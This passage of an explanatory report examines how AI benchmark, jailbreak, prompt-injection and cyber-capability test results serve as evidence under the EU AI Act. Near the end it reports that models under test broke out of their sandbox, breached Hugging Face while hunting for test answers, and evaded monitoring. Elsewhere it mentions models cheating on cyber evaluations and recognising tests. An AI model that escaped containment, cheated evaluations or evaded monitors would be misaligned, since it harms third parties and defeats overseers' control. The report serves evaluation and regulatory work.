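Emmerson and colleagues also let readers switch from a model's average score to its worst-case score, which counts only the lowest score for each question. This lowers the results by about 15 to 37 points. Claude Sonnet 5 drops from 88 to 73, and the small Llama 3.1 8B drops from 72 to 36. Some of the drop would occur even if a model's answers varied only by chance, because the lowest of several results is below their average. Both scores are still useful for legal evidence, since the average is more relevant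 to robustness and the worst case to cybersecurity.

Like COMPL-AI's creators, they say their scores don't measure legal compliance, but readers may not understand this. Of 21 people who tried the website, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

### Other ways to link evidence to the law

COMPL-AI covers what a benchmark can measure about a model. The December 2025 paper *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* starts from the duties of a high-risk system's provider and sets out what an assessor should check. It groups the duties under eleven requirements and lists 66 methods of checking them. Only 13 of these are tests, which examine how something behaves. The other 53 are controls, which examine whether the company has a procedure or safeguard in place.

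The paper also records whether each method examines the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. Only one of the seven methods for Article 15 examines the model itself. It checks calibration, or whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The others include red-teaming and a check that a person can take over if the system fails. A model developer couldn't do most of these for the hiring company.

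COMPL-AI also measures calibration, but as evidence of interpretability under Articles 13 and 14. Both choices are reasonable, because a recruiter who sees "90 per cent confident" beside a score needs that figure to be reliable, both to judge the tool's accuracy and to know when to overrule it. Since the same measurement can be filed under different articles, a company that relies on a ready-made mapping should be able to explain why the result supports the duty in question.

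*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) aims to make each score easier to interpret and does not address the law. An evaluation card is a web page that collects what is publicly known about a result. It shows whether someone else could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports used a comparable set-up. It also briefly summarises what the benchmark measures, its main weakness and its intended use. The cards give no grades and set no pass mark.

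They also trace a headline score back to the exact test that produced it. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on the MATH benchmark is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

The team applied the cards to more than 100,000 published results. Of these, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the team's 5 per cent threshold about half the time. These figures cover public reports, and developers may give the AI Office much more. But the hiring company will often have only the public report, and a score without its settings would not meet the Code's standard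 of reproducibility.

A card would help the company with the password game. It could list who ran the game, the model version and the settings, and include a warning that the attacks came through a chat. But the card's note on intended use describes the benchmark in general, so the company would have to add what it is using the score to prove about its own tool, and under which paragraph of Article 15.

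## Jailbreak and prompt-injection tests of a released model

Fixed benchmarks such as COMPL-AI's password game reuse old attacks. Before releasing a leading model, developers also have people and programs try new attacks on it. They publish some of the results in a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks, but some developers report much more than others. In a comparison of models from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published prompt-injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

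Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is a good example. Anthropic released this model on 1 September 2026 and a newer version, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), in November. Fable 5.1 comes with classifiers, separate programs that block requests in areas such as hacking and dangerous biology. In Anthropic's products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer a blocked request instead, so some of the results for Fable 5.1 are partly results for Opus 4.8.

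### Attacks on the safeguards

Most of the jailbreak tests in the card concern hacking. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests, trying to make it reproduce working attacks on publicly documented software flaws. Its testers found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one break was repair work its policy allows and six produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers got a working attack only with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps.

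The number of successes is 0, 4 or 11, depending on the scoring rule. Anthropic's rule makes sense for judging Fable 5.1 alone, but a criminal with access to two models wouldn't care which of them did the last part. Anthropic expects that weaker models could achieve much the same unaided, which would make the four cases less worrying, but this expectation is not a test result.

Another company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts, some automated and some written by hand, and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. The security firm Gray Swan used an automated attacker. In 24 scenarios with flawed code, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to find flaws, which is permitted, but not to produce a working attack. The attacker also tried to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, whose answers have both innocent and harmful uses. It got useful answers to two dual-use questions and none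 of the harmful ones.

Anthropic's automated attacker can call the model up to 400 times per task. It gets feedback on which requests the safeguards blocked, and a program checks whether the attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as its predecessor, Fable 5.

Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, meaning one that would give attackers a large gain in ability, work on many tasks, take little effort to use and be easy to find. This finding doesn't rule out narrower jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

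A simpler test in the card shows how much the set-up matters. Anthropic sent the model plainly harmful requests in seven languages and counted the harmless responses. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67 per cent of the time through the programming interface with no further instructions, and 99.53 per cent of the time on claude.ai, the company's chat website, which adds its own safety instructions. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.34 and 98.54 per cent respectively, so which model did better depended on the set-up. Neither set-up included the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production. The company with the hiring tool uses the programming interface, so the 99.53 per cent figure for Fable 5.1 doesn't apply to it.

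The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence reports external tests of Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Its researchers used four families of automated attack to pursue 7,826 harmful aims in ten categories, making hundreds of thousands of attempts. They counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated it a success. The models resisted most attacks, but the institute concludes that even the most tested models can still be reliably broken by sustained automated attacks.

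This doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs. The institute covered many kinds of harm and had judges read the model's answers, while Trajectory Labs required a working attack on software. An answer can easily be harmful enough to convince four judges without being a working attack. The rate also depends on the four-out-of-five rule, since requiring only one judge would count some of the failures as successes.

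### Two prompt-injection tests that disagree

Gray Swan ran two prompt-injection tests on Fable 5.1.

The first is a benchmark that the firm built with model developers and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has 37 scenarios in which the model writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. Gray Swan took the 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing those that worked on many models. An attack succeeds if the model takes a harmful action such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money.

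The second test covers only coding and uses an adaptive attacker, a program that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against the newer ones. Gray Swan ran this test with and without probes, which inspect the material a model receives from its tools and flag hidden instructions.

| Model (with reasoning switched on) | Benchmark, 1 try | Benchmark, 15 tries | Adaptive test, no probes: attempts / scenarios | Adaptive test, with probes: attempts / scenarios |
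|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.26% / 31 of 40 | 2.05% / 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.70% / 31 of 40 | 2.42% / 20 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.68% / 27 of 40 | 0.39% / 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | – | – | 0.3% / 7 of 40 | 0.09% / 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 has the lowest rate of any Claude model reported on the benchmark, so Anthropic's summary is correct to call it the company's most robust model to date on that benchmark. But in the adaptive test it does much worse than Opus 5 and the smaller Sonnet 5, so the summary alone would give readers the wrong idea about its robustness in coding.

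The contrast is sharpest in coding. In the benchmark's coding scenarios, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 9.26 per cent of single attempts, a rate about 30 times as high, although the same firm tested the same model on the same kind of work.

Training on the test scenarios probably explains much of this. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they are attacking and can't make 200 attempts without risking discovery. The fallback to an older model may also contribute, since about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs on the benchmark went to Opus 4.8. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post on the two new models, paddo (2026) says that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests was against the fallback model. This is wrong for the benchmark, where four of the five successful attacks hit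 Fable 5.1 itself, but it may be right for the adaptive test.

Anthropic also says that the fallback doesn't make the model less robust. The figures are consistent with this claim but only weakly support it. One of 1,653 attacks succeeded when Opus 4.8 answered (0.06 per cent), and four of 5,471 succeeded when Fable 5.1 did (0.07 per cent). But with a single success, the true rate for Opus 4.8 could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, several times the rate for Fable 5.1. The fallback also happens mostly in coding, where the benchmark's attacks rarely work on either model.

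### The arithmetic of attack success rates

The attack success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. If every attempt fails, the measured rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. With a true rate of 1 per cent, the chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A test with 300 failed attempts and no successes therefore rules out only rates above roughly 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. For other numbers of attempts, if all fail, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by the number of attempts.

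The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no prompt injection succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one attempt, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 1 per cent, an attacker with 100 tries has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). A product that resisted all 300 attempts in testing could therefore still fail against most attackers who try 100 times. To show that such an attacker has at most a 5 per cent chance, the testers would have to lower the upper limit on p to about 0.05 per cent, which takes about 5,800 attempts without a success.

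The 6,500 requests from Trajectory Labs can't go into this formula, because one attempt at a jailbreak may take dozens of requests.

Repeated attempts often aren't independent either. In a Gray Swan benchmark, 4.7 per cent of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts a success rate of 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6 and 63 per cent. Presumably some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who had already failed many times at one was likely to keep failing.

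The adaptive coding test shows the same pattern. With probes, 2.05 per cent of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If that rate had applied equally to every scenario, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 39 of the 40. The attacker broke only 18, which implies a success rate of about 4.6 per cent in those scenarios and zero in the other 22. A company would want to know which of these two groups its own product resembles. The probes cut the number of successful attempts by 78 per cent but protected only 13 of the 31 scenarios that the attacker had broken without them.

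Dependence can also help the attacker, who can reuse a hidden instruction once it works. In Anthropic's example, one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every AI agent that summarises it. The average success rate per attempt matters less in such cases than whether the attacker can find one message that works.

### What to know before comparing two rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, argues that attack success rates often don't support people's conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and each test measures what it is supposed to measure. The results for Claude models include examples where each condition fails.

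The number of attempts is the easiest detail to overlook. Attacks on Fable 5.1 in the benchmark succeed 0.1 per cent of the time when the attacker gets one try and 1.0 per cent when the attacker gets 15. A company that compared its own model's single-try rate with a competitor's 15-try rate could appear ten times safer even if the two models were equally safe.

Two tests with the same name may also contain different attacks. In July, The Decoder reported that Opus 5's attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0 per cent after 15 tries. In September, Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gave Opus 5's rate as 4.8 per cent. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to what it reports, which probably explains most of the increase. Comparing Fable 5.1's September result with Opus 5's July result would therefore underestimate the improvement.

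The choice of attacks can also favour some models over others. Models attacked in Gray Swan's competitions usually do worse on the benchmark because the attacks were made for them, so Anthropic leaves those models out. It reports that the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2 per cent after 15 tries, and that most other companies' models had rates between 24 and 53 per cent. Claude models are probably more robust to these attacks, given the size of the gap, but Gray Swan tested the other models through their public interfaces, and Anthropic doesn't know which safeguards those include.

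Companies also use different scoring rules. In June 2026, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The remaining outputs might count as jailbreaks if the term covers any answer that the model should have refused, but not if the answer has to give a criminal real help.

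Testers also choose the denominator of the attack success rate. In an earlier test of its browser agent, Anthropic divided the number of successful attacks by the number that the model encountered, which excludes attacks planted on pages the agent never opened. Counting every planted attack would lower the rate.

Tests can also be mislabelled. Gray Swan found that some of its earlier runs "without thinking" had let the model reason before answering, because the default setting had changed. The Fable 5.1 card corrects this. A company that relies on a published rate should therefore record the exact model version and settings alongside it, and check later whether the developer has corrected the figure.

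### One benchmark result and three duties

The hiring company might read in the card that the benchmark's tool-use attacks succeeded 0.0 per cent of the time, even after 15 tries. This is a good result from a well-designed test, but how much it helps to meet a legal duty depends on who has that duty.

The result is most useful for Anthropic's own duty under Article 55(1)(a) to conduct and document adversarial testing. The test is adversarial, people outside the company devised the attacks, and the same attacks have been run on other laboratories' models. But the duty concerns systemic risks, and the benchmark counts a small unwanted payment the same as the takeover of a whole computer system. Anthropic would have to sort the successful attacks by how severe and widespread the harm could be. It would also need the adaptive test, since the benchmark's attacks are fixed.

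The Code of Practice calls for a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, so the benchmark covers only the model with safeguards. Anthropic has a single compliance framework for the Code and California's law on frontier models, so the same test may well appear in the documents for both.

Anthropic also has to repeat the tests when it releases a new model, because an update can improve one kind of resistance and weaken another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, reports that the new model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. But as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

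A more basic problem for the hiring company's duty under Article 15(5) is that the benchmark's attackers try to make the model leak data, destroy something or spend money, while a dishonest applicant wants a better score. The benchmark wouldn't count an attack that turned a rejection into an interview as a success, so the 0.0 per cent result is almost no evidence of how well the model resists one.

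The company therefore still needs its own test with doctored CVs, and it should report how many tries the testers had with each one. It should also find out which of Anthropic's protections it gets, because the probes Anthropic runs in many of its own products may not protect another company's tool.

The benchmark doesn't help with the robustness duty in Article 15(4), because it contains only deliberate attacks. However, the card describes what could be a robustness problem. Anthropic gave Fable 5's classifiers a wide "safety margin", so they also block some harmless requests. Fable 5.1 has fewer of these false alarms, but its classifiers are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. The words in a security engineer's or virologist's CV might trigger them.

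If the hiring tool used the fallback, Opus 4.8 would score those applicants while Fable 5.1 scored everyone else. Without the fallback, those applicants might get no score. Either outcome could be hard to reconcile with a duty of consistent performance. The company can check for this by running a few hundred CVs from such professions and recording which model, if any, scores each one.

The same result is also relevant to a duty of secure product design, such as the one in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Suppose a company sells a coding assistant built on Fable 5.1. The adaptive test suggests that a determined attacker will sometimes hijack the assistant, so the company has to design the product to limit the damage a hijacked assistant can do, for example by making it ask before it deletes files or sends data elsewhere.

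To test this, the company can assume that the attack has worked. Testers give the assistant a harmful instruction directly, under customers' default permissions, and record what it manages to do. A benchmark that only records whether the model obeys doesn't measure what it does next. The company would also have to show how quickly it can deliver a fix to customers.

In Anthropic's coding product, probes check what comes into the model and a classifier blocks dangerous actions on the way out. At hypothetical miss rates of 2 per cent for the probes and 10 per cent for the classifier, 0.2 per cent of attacks would get through both, provided the two layers fail independently. An attacker who knows about both can look for an action that neither detects, so the company should test them together.

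### Can testing show that a model is secure?

Critics of such tests object that no number of failed attacks proves a system secure. When every attack in a test fails, the upper limit on the success rate applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. A newly discovered kind can raise the rate from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent overnight. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

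The model may also behave differently in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit isn't a prompt-injection test, but if a model also recognises prompt-injection tests, the rates measured in them could be too low or too high.

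Testing cannot prove that an attack is impossible, but the law does not require such proof. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and Article 55 requires the mitigation of risks. A company can limit the risk by monitoring for attacks as well as testing. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and the company notices and stops the attacker after 10 per cent of failed attempts. An attacker who could keep trying forever would eventually succeed without monitoring, but with it the chance of succeeding before being stopped is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10), or about 9 per cent. Much of that benefit disappears if the attacker can open a new account after being caught, so the company has to be able to recognise the same person or the same attack again.

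Repeated testing can also lower the upper limit on the attack success rate. If the hiring company makes 500 new attack attempts every month and none succeeds, the limit is about 0.6 per cent after the first month and 0.1 per cent after six months, when it has made 3,000 attempts. The six-month figure holds only if the tool has stayed the same and the testers have kept up with new attacks. If the developer replaced the model in the fifth month, only the attempts since then count towards the limit for the new version.

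## Testing what a model can do in a cyberattack

An attack success rate measures how well a model resists attacks. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also assess how well the model could carry out a cyberattack.

Attacks on a model and attacks that use one harm different people. If someone steals a model or tricks a hiring tool, the developer or the tool's customers bear much of the loss, so they have reason to prevent it. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the loss falls on the hospital, which may never have dealt with the developer. The same model could also help attack thousands of other networks, which is why the AI Act and the Code of Practice treat cyber capability as a systemic risk. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that the Act's rules on systemic risk already apply to developers outside the EU that place a model on the European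 market.

### A practice network with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organisations.

AISI used two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Each task tests particular skills in isolation. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, over five runs per task with up to 50 million tokens each. (Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes, so a token limit is a limit on how long it can work.)

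A real break-in can take dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It took over the whole network in three, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

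The simulation lacked defenses that an intruder would face in a real company, such as defenders watching the network and common security tools. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, and AISI gave it access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access, but that these tests cannot establish whether it could attack well-defended ones.

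Later models did as well or better on the same network:

| Model | AISI's result published | The Last Ones solved | 95 per cent range (Wilson method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | by May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | July 2026 | 8 of 10 | 49 to 94% |

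The ranges overlap because ten attempts are too few to rank these models reliably, but the table shows that a model can change while its name stays the same. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version of Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. A developer that had cited the earlier version's failure as evidence of safety would have been wrong within weeks.

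According to Opus 5's system card, as quoted by the blogger onyxdigital in *It was in the system card*, AISI found that Opus 5 did about as well on The Last Ones as Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5. But Anthropic reports in the same card that Opus 5 is substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting software flaws. The Last Ones is probably no longer hard enough to separate the best models, and AISI had warned that this would happen to test environments without defences.

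AISI's shorter tasks have the same problem. It uses them to estimate a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80 per cent of the time when limited to 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with an estimate of 8 months in November 2025. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by so much that AISI could hardly measure their time horizons, because its collection has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

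Both models would probably have reached the eight-hour cyber tier in METR's template. This is uncertain because AISI timed few human experts on its longest tasks, and the tier may be based on different tasks.

### Would it work against a real company?

Some security professionals doubt that these results mean much outside the laboratory. In *Mythos or mirage*, on the site of the security company Airbus Protect, Jowers (2026) expects a "sobering reality check" and advises security architects to look past the marketing.

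AISI's own list of what it left out is the best argument for this view. On an undefended network, a 30 per cent success rate is enough, because an attacker with ten independent tries succeeds at least once about 97 per cent of the time. But if defenders had a 10 per cent chance of noticing each step, an intruder would complete all 32 steps unnoticed only about 3 per cent of the time (0.9^32), and the first alarm could prevent further tries.

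The security company Irregular compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 22 short challenges. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, average success rose from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51 to 52 per cent in evading detection. If models are improving more slowly at evading detection than at the other skills, tests on practice networks without defenders will overstate how quickly the danger to defended companies is growing.

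Other tests suggest that the skills carry over to real products. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planting any flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile device. The security firm XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview and called it "a major advance", according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer software flaws than Opus 4.6. But Astra solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges and had no success against fully hardened targets. In one browser test, Irregular had switched off a protection that users would normally have.

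Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different targets. Success on a practice network is good evidence that a model could harm poorly defended organisations, which is enough to justify safeguards, but it is weak evidence that the model could harm a bank with a round-the-clock security team. Failure is even weaker evidence of what a model cannot do, since a longer run or a newer version may succeed. AISI is now building practice networks with active defences.

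### From test result to security level

A test result is useful for a safety decision only if the testers measured the model's full ability. According to Anthropic's system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, including the fallback to Opus 4.8. It therefore scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, although Mythos 5 is far better at developing working attacks. A tester with access only to Fable 5 would have underestimated Mythos 5's ability. This is why the Code calls for testing a version with the fewest safeguards. Such tests need strong containment. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

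Results can also overstate what a model can do. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Scores can also be too high because a model has seen the test material in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score for the model on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws.

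The next step is to compare the results with a threshold. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches it if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

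On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. It introduced stronger protection and encryption for the weights, isolated test environments, limits on network access and more monitoring, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, because OpenAI regards its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do.

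OpenAI's experts then had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The operating system took less than 12 hours. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the Critical threshold and that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards.

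OpenAI still had to use judgement, because the threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while the expert tests covered a browser and an operating system, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but another company could use the same vague wording to argue that its model fell short of the threshold.

OpenAI released Astra two days later but restricted its advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack, but with Daybreak Blue access it completed 92 per cent.

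The gap between these two figures matters for the law. The 2.4 per cent figure helps to show whether the public release is safe. But someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards, so security for the weights has to be based on the higher figure.

The result of an evaluation under Article 55(1)(a) of the Act helps determine what counts as "adequate" cybersecurity under point (d). The Act doesn't specify which result requires which level of protection, and METR's template calls for a higher RAND level than Google's framework does. OpenAI's announcements about Astra don't mention a RAND level, so outsiders can't tell which thieves its new measures are meant to stop.

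Timing is also a problem. OpenAI reached its first conclusion within days of the test results, but a company can't rebuild its security in a few days. By then the weights already exist, and someone could steal them. The Code's tests during training and its forward-looking Security Goal reduce this problem.

One of OpenAI's tests contributes to both duties more directly. In Sandbox Bench, the model attacks software components modelled on some that OpenAI uses in its internal systems. Astra broke 10 of the 22 components, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. The result is evidence of the model's cyber capability and shows OpenAI where its own defences need work. It doesn't show that a thief could get in, because the real components have further layers of protection.

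### How the EU got access to the models

EU officials can check such results for themselves only if they can use the models. Newman and Figueiredo (2026) reported on 11 May, in *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*, that OpenAI planned to voluntarily offer the AI Office access to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026), the Commission didn't yet know which EU body would receive the model, and Anthropic had not agreed to share Mythos.

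The Commission could not require access to Mythos at the time. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesperson said it would secure access "if needed" once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Anthropic offered access before then, after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's voluntary programme for giving selected organisations early access.

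ENISA waited more than three months for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Pisonero Hernández explains in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that ENISA and Anthropic first had to agree on secure access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that a US government order barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 until 30 June.

The Commission has presented a cybersecurity plan for AI, as Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* reported on 7 July 2026. The plan can't oblige an American company to hand over a model, but it could make access easier to arrange. The Commission and ENISA are working on a blueprint for structured access to advanced models. According to Techzine, this includes a secure testing platform that should be ready by the end of 2026.

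On 10 September, only a week after GPT-6 Astra came out, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to both Astra and Mythos 5. ENISA had previously received GPT-5.6-Cyber from OpenAI (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

By then the Commission had a legal power to demand access under Article 92, which lets it evaluate a model when a provider's information is insufficient or when it needs to investigate systemic risks. ENISA does not have this power. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* attributes the power to Article 55, but that article only sets duties for providers. The Commission credited "constructive collaboration" for the access to Mythos 5, and OpenAI also appears to have shared Astra voluntarily.

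Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer can set the terms. ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defensive purposes, such as finding flaws so that their owners can fix them. This is useful, but it doesn't measure how much the model would help a criminal, which the AI Office needs to know under Article 55. No one has said publicly which safeguards were switched on in ENISA's version. ENISA also didn't get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier and which matches or exceeds Mythos 5 in the company's own cyber tests.

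The delay matters because other models catch up. AISI found in July that the best openly available models had the cyber capabilities of closed models from four to seven months earlier. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and by then openly available models may have been close to Mythos Preview's level. CEPS sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, but notes that Glasswing's early access went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which could already afford good security.

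## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the first enforcement

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability turned into a real attack on another company. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cyberattack tasks, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a research model it never meant to release. To measure the models' full capabilities, the company had reduced their refusals and left out the classifiers that block such activity in its products. The models exploited weaknesses in the test environment, including a previously unknown software flaw, to reach the internet. They then compromised parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), they were looking for the answers to the test.

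The attack on Hugging Face involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped it. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack. It said its own security team had also noticed the activity, but didn't say in its announcement when.

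OpenAI's technical report of 26 August showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Drawing on a conference talk by two OpenAI employees, Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, that the monitoring meant to catch this behaviour missed it, and that an unrelated outage revealed it only about two months later.

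Anthropic reported similar cases on 31 July, saying that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The European Commission was already in talks with both companies, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo).

### One event, three duties

The Hugging Face incident bears on three of the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act: evaluation, cybersecurity and incident reporting.

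The evaluation duty helps explain why the test was so dangerous. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, calls for testing a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. But the missing safeguards might have stopped the attack. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. A developer could monitor such a test by keeping the classifiers running and having them alert staff instead of blocking the model, which needn't lower the model's score.

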